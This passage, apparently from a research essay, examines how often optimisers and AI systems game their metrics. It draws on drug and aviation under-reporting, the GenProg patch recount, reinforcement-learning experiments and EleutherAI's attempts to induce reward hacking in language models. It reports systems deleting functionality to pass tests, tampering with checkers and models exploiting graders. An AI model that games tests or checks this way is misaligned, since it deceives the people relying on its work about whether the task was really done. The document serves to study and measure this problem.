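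These figures vary too much to give a reliable correction for a count of reports. The true number of cases is about 17 times the number of reports if 94% are missing, but less than 6 times if 82% are missing and 50 times if 98% are missing. The correction therefore varies ninefold even across the middle half of the studies. For metric gaming, nobody has a comparable set of studies from which to take even a rough correction.

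The review also shows that it is risky to assume people report two types of event equally often. In five general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median under-reporting was 95% for all side effects but 80% for the more serious ones. Doctors therefore reported about 5% of all reactions and 20% of serious ones, so serious reactions would make up about four times as large a share of reports as of actual reactions. In hospital studies, under-reporting of serious reactions stayed at 95%, so a correction from general practice would not have worked there. Reporting also varies with the people who do it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

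Regulators still learn a good deal from the reports. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, even a single well-documented case can count as a "signal", a concern that deserves investigation. The agency also recommends dividing the number of reports by an estimate of how many people took the drug. It calls the result a reporting rate and says this is not an incidence rate "for either absolute or comparative purposes".

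A reporting rate can still work as a rough lower bound. Suppose 20 people in a million normally suffer liver failure each year, and doctors report 60 cases a year per million users of a new drug. The true figure may be even higher, since doctors probably miss some cases, so the regulator has good reason to investigate. But a reporting rate of 10 per million would not show that the drug was safe, because doctors might have reported only a tenth of the cases.

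Analysts also compare the fraction of one drug's reports that mention, say, liver failure with the same fraction for all drugs. One could do the same with complaints about AI agents. If 12% of the complaints about one agent mentioned gaming, compared with 6% for all agents, the ratio would be 2. For drugs, the FDA treats such ratios as a way to generate hypotheses, because reporting biases can differ between products and change over time. Similarly, an agent that games no more often than others might have a ratio of 2 because its users check its work more carefully.

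To find the rate of a side effect, medical researchers start with the people who took the drug. In a cohort study, they follow a group of these patients and record who suffers the side effect and who doesn't. They can also search insurance claims, which cover both kinds of patient, and check a sample of the cases against medical records. In England, researchers identified every patient who had received certain newly marketed drugs and sent questionnaires about what had happened since to the prescribing doctors, including those whose patients had stayed well.

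Even with these methods, the denominator can be hard to establish. The FDA notes in its guidance that it can be hard to exclude patients who were never at risk, for instance because they took too little of the drug. A study of gaming would have the same difficulty excluding projects with a sound metric. Rare events also require large samples. The FDA considers clinical trials impractical in almost all cases when an event affects fewer than about one patient in 2,000 to 3,000, and suggests observational studies instead.

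### Reports of aviation incidents

Aviation workers have an unusual incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to the ASRS within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally waive the penalty. This brings in reports that pilots would otherwise withhold for fear of punishment, but it also makes the chance of a report depend on whether the pilot might face a penalty. The FAA adds that some people don't know about the system and that willingness to report differs across the industry. It advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

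Even expert reporters may get details wrong. Senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement. The public database also contains only a selection of the submitted reports, fewer than 20% according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In the formula for catalogues, *s* is therefore below 0.2, but *d* and *w* remain unknown.

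The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains why a large number of reports can't make up for this. In a probability sample, statisticians choose cases by a known random procedure, so they can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole. Voluntary reports aren't chosen this way, so statisticians can't do the same calculation for them.

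Aviation analysts calculate accident rates by dividing the number of accidents by the number of departures or flight hours. In the 1990s, several airlines began analysing flight recorder data to study less serious events. These data can cover every flight on a properly equipped aircraft, whether or not the crew noticed anything odd. But small private aircraft usually don't carry the recorders, and the data don't show what the pilot intended. The Council also cautions that nobody has shown that changes in the rate of minor incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. Similarly, an accurate rate of exploits in training would not necessarily predict how many deployed systems will have one.

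Surveys can fill some of the gaps. The National Research Council describes how the US government began a regular crime survey in 1972 because police statistics seriously underestimated crime, since many victims never go to the police. In 2005, the survey interviewed people in about 68,000 households. Its totals are similar to the police statistics for some serious crimes, which victims usually report, but can differ widely for other crimes.

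A survey of researchers, like the one Lehman and colleagues suggest, could in principle do the same for metric gaming, but such a project can easily fail. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a NASA survey of more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. The pilots reported both the incidents they had seen and the hours and flights they had flown, so the survey had a denominator. The National Research Council nevertheless concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends, because several aspects of the survey's design were deficient.

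Keeping a complete record of an optimiser's runs, and checking the ordinary-looking results as well as the strange ones, avoids the need to rely on anyone's memory. Researchers have done this for programs that evolve software repairs, and gaming turned out to be more common than the well-known anecdotes had suggested.

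## Recounting evolved software repairs with every attempt included

Automated program repair uses one program to fix faults in another. An evolutionary repair program starts with faulty code and a suite of tests, at least one of which the code fails. It evolves edited versions of the code and scores each by the tests it passes. The test score is the metric, and the true objective is code that does what its developers intended.

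Program repair is a good field for measuring how often systems game their metrics. Researchers choose a list of defects before they start, which gives the rate a denominator. Anyone with the files can rerun the repaired code years later and usually compare it with a human developer's fix for the same defect.

GenProg is one of the best-known evolutionary repair programs. It can delete a statement or copy one from elsewhere in the same code, and it stops when a version passes every test or time runs out. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects for about $8 each. The defects came from widely used software such as the programming language PHP, the image library libtiff and the compression tool gzip.

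GenProg also appears in the Lehman collection of anecdotes, which describes it as "often successful" but sometimes strange. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as in order. In another, the metric compared each version's output with target files. One version deleted the files, which gave it and all its rivals perfect scores. A third metric limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues add that better metrics or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to properly debugged programs in every case. A reader would probably conclude that GenProg usually worked and occasionally did something funny.

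### What the patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked all 414 patches that GenProg's developers had published for the 55 defects. They first looked for *plausible patches*, meaning those where the patched software gives the right output on every available test. GenProg was supposed to accept only plausible patches, but just 110 of the 414 were plausible, covering 18 defects.

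The other 304 had passed because the test scripts for PHP and libtiff were faulty. The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script meant to test it. One accepted patch, shown in conference slides by Qi and colleagues, made PHP quit at once with exit code 0, which signals success. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, not the image the software produced.

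Qi and colleagues then found that only 5 of the plausible patches were correct, and these fixed 2 of the 105 defects. The researchers had a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect patch, so their findings don't depend on opinion alone.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality. Often the only test that used the faulty feature was the one the software failed, so once GenProg removed the feature, the software passed every test. For example, libtiff had a badly written check for numbers too large to store. One test triggered the check by mistake, but no test required it to catch a number that really was too large. GenProg removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. Another repair left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

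Two related repair programs did little better. RSRepair makes similar edits but searches at random instead of evolving them. Its developers tried it on 24 of the defects that GenProg had supposedly fixed and reported success on all of them. Qi and colleagues checked up to five patches for each defect and found plausible patches for 10 defects and correct ones for 2. AE, which searches more systematically, reportedly fixed 54 of the full set of 105 defects, but it had plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. Thirty-seven of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27 removed functionality.

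Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to always be true or always be false, or makes a function return early. On the same 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, matching AE's result and beating GenProg's. A high score on these tests was therefore poor evidence that a program could repair defects.

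The recount was possible because GenProg's developers had published their patches, tests and software. Qi and colleagues also wanted to examine PAR, another well-known repair program, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

### Several rates from one set of patches

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites Qi and colleagues for "overfitting" rates of 92% to 98% for these programs. In this field, an overfitting patch passes all the available tests but is incorrect, so the denominator should contain only patches that pass those tests, or defects with at least one such patch.

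The two percentages appear to come from a different calculation. RSRepair had no correct patch for 22 of its 24 defects (92%), and GenProg had none for 103 of its 105 (98%). But GenProg never reported a patch for 50 of those 103 defects, and for another 37 none of its patches really passed the tests, so only the remaining 16 had patches that overfitted.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
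| Defects tried | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No correct patch, as a share of defects tried | 103/105 (98%) | 22/24 (92%) | 102/105 (97%) |
| No correct patch, as a share of reported fixes | 53/55 (96%) | 22/24 (92%) | 51/54 (94%) |
| No correct patch, as a share of defects with a plausible patch | 16/18 (89%) | 8/10 (80%) | 24/27 (89%) |

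The overfitting rates are 80% to 89% by the usual definition. They are still very high, but the correction matters when comparing these programs with later ones.

The right figure is much lower for some purposes, such as estimating how likely GenProg is to produce a plausible but wrong patch when a programmer runs it on a new defect. With working test scripts, this happened for 16 of the 105 defects, or 15%, and for most defects GenProg would have found nothing.

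We can also estimate how often GenProg exploited a gap in the tests when one existed. For 26 defects, at least one of the four programs, including Kali, found a plausible patch, but none found a correct one. At least 26 of the 105 defects therefore had tests with an exploitable gap. GenProg exploited 16 of these, or 62%. The true rate would be lower if other tests had gaps that none of the programs found.

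### Were the incorrect patches exploits?

The broken test scripts gave these patches full marks, and an optimiser's metric is the score it actually receives, so the patches can be counted as gaming even though the broken scripts were arguably not GenProg's mistake. Counting them gives a rate of 53 of 55 reported fixes. To find out what happens when test scripts work properly, we should leave these patches out and use 16 of 18.

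GenProg also had few chances to find a correct patch. SPR, a later repair program by two of the same researchers, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of those patches were among the edits available to GenProg. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests, it produced 13 new patches for 2 defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. In the Lehman anecdotes, by contrast, closing the loopholes led to working programs.

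GenProg's high rate may therefore reflect its limited abilities more than any special tendency to exploit tests. More capable programs had lower rates. The slides list plausible patches from SPR for 41 defects and correct ones for 11 of these. For Prophet, which also learned from successful human repairs, the figures are 42 and 15. (The paper's counts of correct patches each differ by one.) That gives overfitting rates of 73% for SPR and 64% for Prophet, compared with 89% for GenProg. Yet SPR and Prophet overfitted on more defects (30 and 27, against GenProg's 16) because they found plausible patches more often, so a catalogue of only incorrect patches would make the better programs look worse.

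A harder objection is that an incorrect patch may be a real repair that misses some cases. A stricter count could include only patches that remove functionality. For 14 of the 18 defects, all of GenProg's plausible patches removed functionality. In 2 of the 14, removing code was the correct repair, which leaves 12. For two more defects, the patches resemble changes that programmers make on purpose. One stops the web server lighttpd from quitting when it reads an unfamiliar setting, and the other avoids a memory error in the network tool Wireshark by never releasing the memory. Without these two, GenProg gamed its metric on 10 of the 18 defects, or 56%.

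Qi and colleagues caution that tests with better coverage might give different results. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, not bugs.

Even at 56%, gaming was far more common than the anecdotes suggest. A patch that removes a safety check looks like a success to anyone who sees only the test score. Several research groups had published papers about GenProg's patches, but Qi and colleagues found no earlier study that had systematically checked whether the patches were correct. One study had found that people could maintain the patched code as accurately as code with human repairs, and with less effort, which is less surprising if most of the patches only removed something.

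A catalogue can therefore suggest too little gaming as well as too much. The Lehman collection left out both dull exploits and successes from GenProg, and the missing exploits mattered more. These results don't give a rate of gaming for deployed systems, because they come from research trials on old defects, unlike the later use of repair programs at companies such as Facebook and Bloomberg.

### The response from GenProg's developers

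Qi and colleagues thank Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, for feedback on a draft of their paper. Perhaps the closest thing to a published reply is *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues, because another GenProg developer, Claire Le Goues, co-wrote it. The researchers ran GenProg and RSRepair on 778 faulty programs students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so they could use one to guide the repair and hold back the other to check it.

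The median GenProg patch passed all the tests that had guided the repair but only 75% of those held back. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and RSRepair were as likely to break something as to fix it. But the students' own repairs also overfitted, and the repair programs did no worse. Incomplete tests mislead people too, although beginners are easy to match. Many of GenProg's patches must also have been partly right to pass 75% of the held-back tests, which supports the objection that an incorrect patch is not always an exploit.

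In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues expanded the 105 defects to 185 and added what they call "more rigorous validation". By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, GenProg's developers had corrected one of the PHP faults, but the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes.

### Later repair programs

Repair methods that don't rely on evolution or random search also overfit. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied four methods that use the tests to infer what value a faulty expression should have, then construct a new expression that produces it. They also held back a second test suite, and between 54% and about 90% of the patches failed at least one test in it, depending on the method and the set of programs.

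Ye and colleagues summarise these results as 73% to 81%, which appear to be averages over the four methods for programs from a coding contest (73%) and student assignments (81%). Le and colleagues divided by plausible patches, so the fair comparison is with 80% to 89% for GenProg and its relatives. This comparison shows a much smaller improvement than the one suggested by the "92% to 98%" figure.

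Even this comparison is rough, because Qi and colleagues analysed each patch individually, while Le and colleagues used a second set of tests, which can miss faults. Ye and colleagues generated millions of extra tests for 638 patches, and the tests exposed only 72% of the patches that human analysts had labelled incorrect.

A single setting can also change the rate. Angelix, one of the four methods, normally starts with two tests when it works out what an expression should do. With that setting, it produced 81 patches for the contest programs, of which 54% overfitted. When Le and colleagues made it start with all the available tests, it produced 126 patches, of which 81% overfitted.

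More recent studies examine how much trouble incorrect patches cause in practice. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, ran ten repair programs on the same set of Java bugs under the same conditions. After three hours, the median number of different patches per program and bug was two, few enough for a developer to read them all. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, reused the patches from this experiment, which ran for eight hours in total, and added patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair program based on a language model.

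| | Ten older programs | RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect patches | 690 of 819 (84%) | 107 of 170 (63%) |
| Bugs with only incorrect patches | 47 of 92 (51%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

The rates per patch are much higher than the rates per bug because a few bugs attract many incorrect patches. One bug in a mathematics library had 97 incorrect patches and 3 correct ones. For RepairLLaMA, 63% of patches were wrong, but a developer who read every patch would have found a correct one for 84% of the bugs that had patches.

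### Telling correct patches from incorrect ones

All these rates depend on somebody judging which patches are correct, and experts can disagree. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which three repair programs produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. The researchers behind one program called it correct, those behind another called it overfitting, and the third team could not decide. Outside experts then judged it to be overfitting. But when Ye and colleagues discussed it with two of the teams, everyone agreed that it was correct. Ye and colleagues also found 10 patches that their creators had wrongly labelled correct.

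Automatic detectors could in principle do this work faster. Williams and colleagues tested six, but left one out of the main comparison because it crashed on about half the older programs' patches. They estimated how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one, with a detector's help or by picking patches at random. If *K* of *N* patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in *n* random picks is

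*1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One bug had 8 correct patches and 21 incorrect ones. Eight random picks give a 95% chance of finding a correct patch.

Random selection matched or beat the detectors on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs, which the abstract reports as "outperforms". The comparison favours random selection in two ways. First, 16 of the bugs had only correct patches, so random selection could not do worse. On the other 29, it matched or beat the best detector in 55% of cases and the worst in 93%. Second, Williams and colleagues assumed that a developer using a detector would read every incorrect patch it had let through before reaching a correct one. For the bug with 29 patches, the detector Invalidator let through all 21 incorrect ones, so its score was 22. But a developer who picked at random from all 29 would probably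 need to read no more than 8. The detectors are still not much help, since one rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs and another did so for 29.

These errors also distort any measured rate. Williams and colleagues compared the detectors on 798 patches from the older programs, of which 84% were incorrect. LLM4PatchCorrect, a detector based on a language model, caught 87% of the incorrect patches but also rejected 55% of the correct ones. Counting its rejections would give an incorrect share of about 82%, close to the truth because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Invalidator rejected only 8% of the correct patches but caught just 35% of the incorrect ones, so the same count would give about 31%.

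## Reinforcement learning experiments in which the true objective is known

The rates for software repairs depended on people judging which patches were correct, and the judges sometimes disagreed. Reinforcement learning researchers can avoid this problem by defining the true objective themselves. They write it as a formula, the *true reward*, and train the agent only on a different formula, the metric. They calculate the true reward for every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong, so they can measure how often gaming occurs across all runs.

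This design only works if a computer can calculate the true reward, which usually means a simulation, a game or a small puzzle. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true reward of a task is often hard or impossible to compute. It introduces a minimal task in which a language model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the tests, so that researchers can tell which it did. The rate of gaming measured in such an experiment is accurate for the tasks and metrics the researchers chose, but these may have little in common with the ones people use.

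### Random tasks with random metrics

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate how common the problem is across a wide range of tasks. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random networks with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two rewards at random, *R₀* and *R₁*. They used *R₀* as the true reward and mixed the two to make metrics:

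*metric = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁*

When *t* is 0, the metric is the true reward, and it moves further from the true reward as *t* rises to 1. Each pair of rewards gave ten metrics, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it.

Karwowski and colleagues then trained agents on each metric at 27 increasing levels of *optimisation pressure*. An agent acts at random under no pressure and follows the best possible *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) for the metric under full pressure. In between, it favours actions that score well but keeps some randomness, which the researchers added in two different ways. They scaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.

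Their main measure is the size of the drop in true reward:

*drop = highest true reward at any pressure − true reward at full pressure*

The drop is the highest true reward minus the true reward when the agent has fully optimised the metric, so a rise to 0.8 followed by a fall to 0.7 is a drop of 0.1. (An appendix to the paper reverses the subtraction, so drops are negative there.) The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The paper's introduction says that such drops occur "with high probability", but in the other 80.7% of cases the true reward was highest when the agent had fully optimised the metric.

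### Why more optimisation can lower the true reward

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later actions. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each corner is a policy without randomness. An optimiser moves through this shape in whatever direction raises the metric fastest. While it is inside the shape, the true reward rises too, as long as the directions that raise the two fastest are less than 90 degrees apart. When the optimiser reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

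For example, suppose a warehouse robot divides 90 minutes between packing, scanning labels and standing idle. The true reward is 2 points for each minute of packing and 1 for each minute of scanning. The metric reverses these values, giving 1 point for packing and 2 for scanning. The robot starts with 30 minutes of each activity.

| | Packing | Scanning | Idle | Metric | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
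| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| No idle time left | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 | 130 |
| Highest metric | 0 | 90 | 0 | 180 | 90 |

The metric rises fastest if the robot adds two minutes of scanning for every minute of packing. The metric and the true reward both rise until the idle time runs out. After that, the robot can only scan more by packing less, so the metric keeps rising while the true reward falls by 40, back to 90. The best possible true reward is 180, so the drop is 40/180, or 0.22 of the maximum.

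A tiny change to the metric can determine whether there is a drop. If the metric gave 10 points for packing and 9 for scanning, the robot would end up packing for all 90 minutes, which also earns the highest true reward, but if the points were swapped, it would end up only scanning.

In a bigger task, the optimiser reaches one side after another, and the true reward may start to fall at any of them. Drops are therefore more likely when the pressure is higher and when the metric is further from the true reward. In follow-up experiments, more distant metrics produced larger drops, but distance explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference.

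### What the 19.3% leaves out

Any drop above zero counted, and most were probably small. In one follow-up experiment, the average drop was just under 3% of the range from the worst policy to the best, counting cases without a drop as zero. In several others it was below 1%. An agent whose true reward peaks at 0.92 and finishes at 0.91 has hardly failed its true objective. But if the true reward rises to 0.3 and stays there, the drop is zero even though optimising the metric has produced a poor policy.

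The data points are not independent either. Ten metrics share each pair of rewards, and each metric was used with both training methods, so the 30,400 points come from about 1,520 pairs. This dependence could raise the 95% margin of error from 0.4 percentage points to as much as 2, which is still small.

A much bigger problem is that nobody chooses metrics by mixing random numbers into the true objective. A designer would reject many of these metrics at a glance, which might make gaming rarer in practice. But designers also forget things that matter to them, and their simulators have bugs. The artificial worlds have no bugs, so agents in them could not exploit any, as simulated robots did when they learned to fly or slide along the ground.

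Metrics that lower the true reward from the start are almost absent as well. With such a metric, the true reward is highest when there is no optimisation pressure, which counts as a drop under the formula but not under the paper's description, in which the true reward first rises and then falls. The question rarely comes up in this experiment because every metric except the most distant contains some of the true reward. It does come up in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), where researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the one that scored highest on a learned metric. With some metrics, the true reward collapsed as soon as this selection began. With others, it fell or stayed flat at first and then suddenly rose when there were more answers to choose from, so stopping the experiment early would have led to the opposite conclusion.

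The 19.3% figure also applies only when the optimiser maximises the metric as far as it can. Karwowski and colleagues designed a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on how far the metric is from the true reward. With the correct limit, the rule prevented every drop in the same experiments, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world.

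### Nine hand-built metrics

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used more realistic tasks and metrics that a person might choose. They paired nine flawed metrics with true rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each pair, they trained agents of very different sizes on the metric and recorded their scores on both.

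In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward depended on average journey time, but the metric used average speed. Small agents merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

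The true reward fell in five of the nine pairs, a result Skalse and colleagues later cited as reward hacking. In four of the five, the fall was sudden, and agents above a certain size behaved differently from smaller ones. Tests on small agents would have given little warning. A positive correlation between the metric and the true reward gave little warning either, since Pan and colleagues found one in nearly every case they checked.

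Even the count of five depends on how reward hacking is defined. In one of the *Riverraid* pairs, the metric rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents did better on both, so Pan and colleagues recorded no reward hacking. But some agents had found a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level, where it could survive without shooting. If one agent exploiting the metric is enough to count as reward hacking, the count is six out of nine.

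Counting agents instead of pairs gives yet another figure. To test automatic detectors, Pan and colleagues labelled 74 trained agents from five of the pairs, 38 (51%) of them as problematic. One of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing each agent's true reward with the others' and left out ambiguous agents, so the 51% describes this test set, not how often agents go wrong.

Pan and colleagues made all nine metrics flawed on purpose, so their result can't show how many real metrics have a flaw. At most it suggests how often agents exploit flaws of this kind when researchers train a range of agents and check for exploitation at every size. Even if the nine pairs had been a random sample of real metrics, a result of five out of nine would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of anywhere from 21% to 86%.

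Other test metrics are even less representative. For one experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers added a bonus to the true reward and adjusted the bonus until the policy that scored best on the resulting metric ranked in the bottom quarter by true reward. An agent that fully optimises this metric will always do badly, so the experiment is useful for testing a remedy but not for estimating how often gaming happens.

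### Metrics that an agent could game in principle

Skalse and colleagues studied the question mathematically. They call a metric *hackable* if it scores one policy above another when the true reward scores them the other way round. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point per room. A metric that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A metric that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

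The metric stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, earns an average of half a point on both the metric and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns nothing on the metric but a full point of true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the metric.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, a metric is safe from gaming only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the metric doesn't help. If the agent must choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, however, a safe metric of some other kind always exists.

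This theorem shows what is possible, not how often it happens. The warehouse robot's metric with 10 points for packing and 9 for scanning is hackable. It gives 60 minutes of scanning a higher score (540 points) than 45 minutes of packing (450 points), while the true reward is 60 points for the scanning and 90 for the packing. Yet a robot that starts with 30 minutes of each activity and optimises this metric ends up with the best possible plan, because it never encounters the pair of plans that the metric ranks wrongly. By the same theorem, nearly all the metrics in the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues must have been hackable, but only about a fifth of the data points showed a drop.

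Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable metric is far from certain to lead to hacking. They add that their definition may be too strict, because it also treats good policies with low scores as a problem, although an optimiser is unlikely to find them. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. Three years later, METR found o3 gaming its metric in every run of one research task.

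### Comparing agents with a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan wanted a definition that a reasonable metric could satisfy. They start from a *base policy*, such as the way people already drive. A metric counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the metric earns less true reward than the base policy.

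A run can show the drop without counting as reward hacking under this definition. Suppose the warehouse robot's base policy is to spend 30 minutes on each activity. The first metric correlates with the true reward at 0.5 under this policy, so it qualifies. After optimisation, the robot scans for all 90 minutes. Its true reward has fallen from a peak of 130 to 90, but the base policy also earned 90, so this is not reward hacking. If the base policy had been 50 minutes of packing, 20 of scanning and 20 of idling, it would have earned 120, and the same final plan would count as reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking under this definition therefore depends on the base policy. For a company replacing an existing system, the old system is often the natural comparison.

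Even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee a good result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model:

| | How often the model gives it | True value | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The metric correlates with the true value at about 0.88 before optimisation. But the rare third answer scores highest on the metric, so an optimiser that always chooses it lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.4.

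Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings, including three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. Agents trained only on the metric earned less true reward than the base policy in all five. Agents that were also penalised for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy earned more than it did in all five, at least with the best strength of penalty. Changing the training method therefore reduced the number of settings with gaming from five to zero. Neither figure estimates a general rate, because the researchers chose settings where gaming was already known to occur and used the true reward to pick the best penalty.

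What counts as reward hacking also depends on which objective researchers treat as the true one. In the blood sugar simulation, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the metric and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, which was classed as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported reward hacking, but with health as the true objective and a metric that put the cost of insulin first.

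For language models, even the "true" reward may be a stand-in. One of the five settings used a large model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller one as the metric. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on the large model's reward for comparison, because with enough optimisation that reward could be gamed too.

### When gaming hardly appears

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, set out to study how reward hacking emerges when language models learn to program. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker, which provides the metric, and a secure one, which stands in for the true objective. The problem descriptions also contain hints that a model can use to work out the exploit.

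The researchers mainly trained two Qwen 3 models and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions explicitly told them to look for exploits. In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of this gap was not gaming, because the flawed checker also passed honest solutions that contained mistakes.

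One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows now and then. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* reports that, at the very start of training on examples of exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b exploited a checker in only 2 of about 10,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance that any of 16 attempts at a problem contains an exploit is about 0.3%, so training almost never has an exploit to reward. The AI company Prime Intellect likewise found that the frequency of an exploit before training can predict whether it takes hold.

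EleutherAI later trained a Qwen 3 model on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking. According to the description of this model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, it exploited the checkers in 2.1% of attempts when asked to, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning led to almost total exploitation within tens of training steps when many of the problems allowed the exploits the model already tended to use, but not when few did. Other researchers have produced reward hacking more easily. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions that AISI, a British government institute, got it consistently from GPT-OSS and another family of open models on programming problems.

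EleutherAI published its failure, but many teams probably don't publish theirs. Suppose 20 teams try to produce gaming in training and 8 succeed. If all 8 publish but only 2 of the 12 unsuccessful teams do, gaming will appear in 8 of the 10 published experiments (80%) but only 40% of those carried out. The published record would be misleading even if each paper counted its own runs correctly.

Even researchers who publish everything can skew the record by changing the experiment until gaming appears. After disappointing results with reinforcement learning, EleutherAI trained several models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on other types of exploit. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS-20b used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and the larger Qwen model in fewer than 5%. The team decided to concentrate on GPT-OSS. That choice makes sense because the team needs examples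 of gaming to study, but its later experiments will tend to show more gaming than experiments on randomly chosen models would.

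## Collecting and weighing reports from industrial practitioners

Researchers who measure gaming in experiments often choose metrics because they know them to be flawed. People who train or use optimisers at companies work with the metrics that matter for deployed systems, so we could learn more from their reports about how often those systems game their metrics. But a practitioner may be describing an exploit that appeared in training, one that the team removed before release, or one that reached users.

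### A top concern among people who build training tasks

AI companies train language models on large collections of tasks, each with an automatic grader that scores the model's attempts. For a 2026 article from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, about how companies make and use these tasks. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build tasks, at the leading AI labs, and at "neolabs" (newer model developers such as Cursor).

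Interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important sign of a good task. One researcher described models that search for a published solution or look up later versions of the code that already contain the bug fix. A start-up founder said checking for such exploits takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain add that models have become better at not gaming their graders over the past year.

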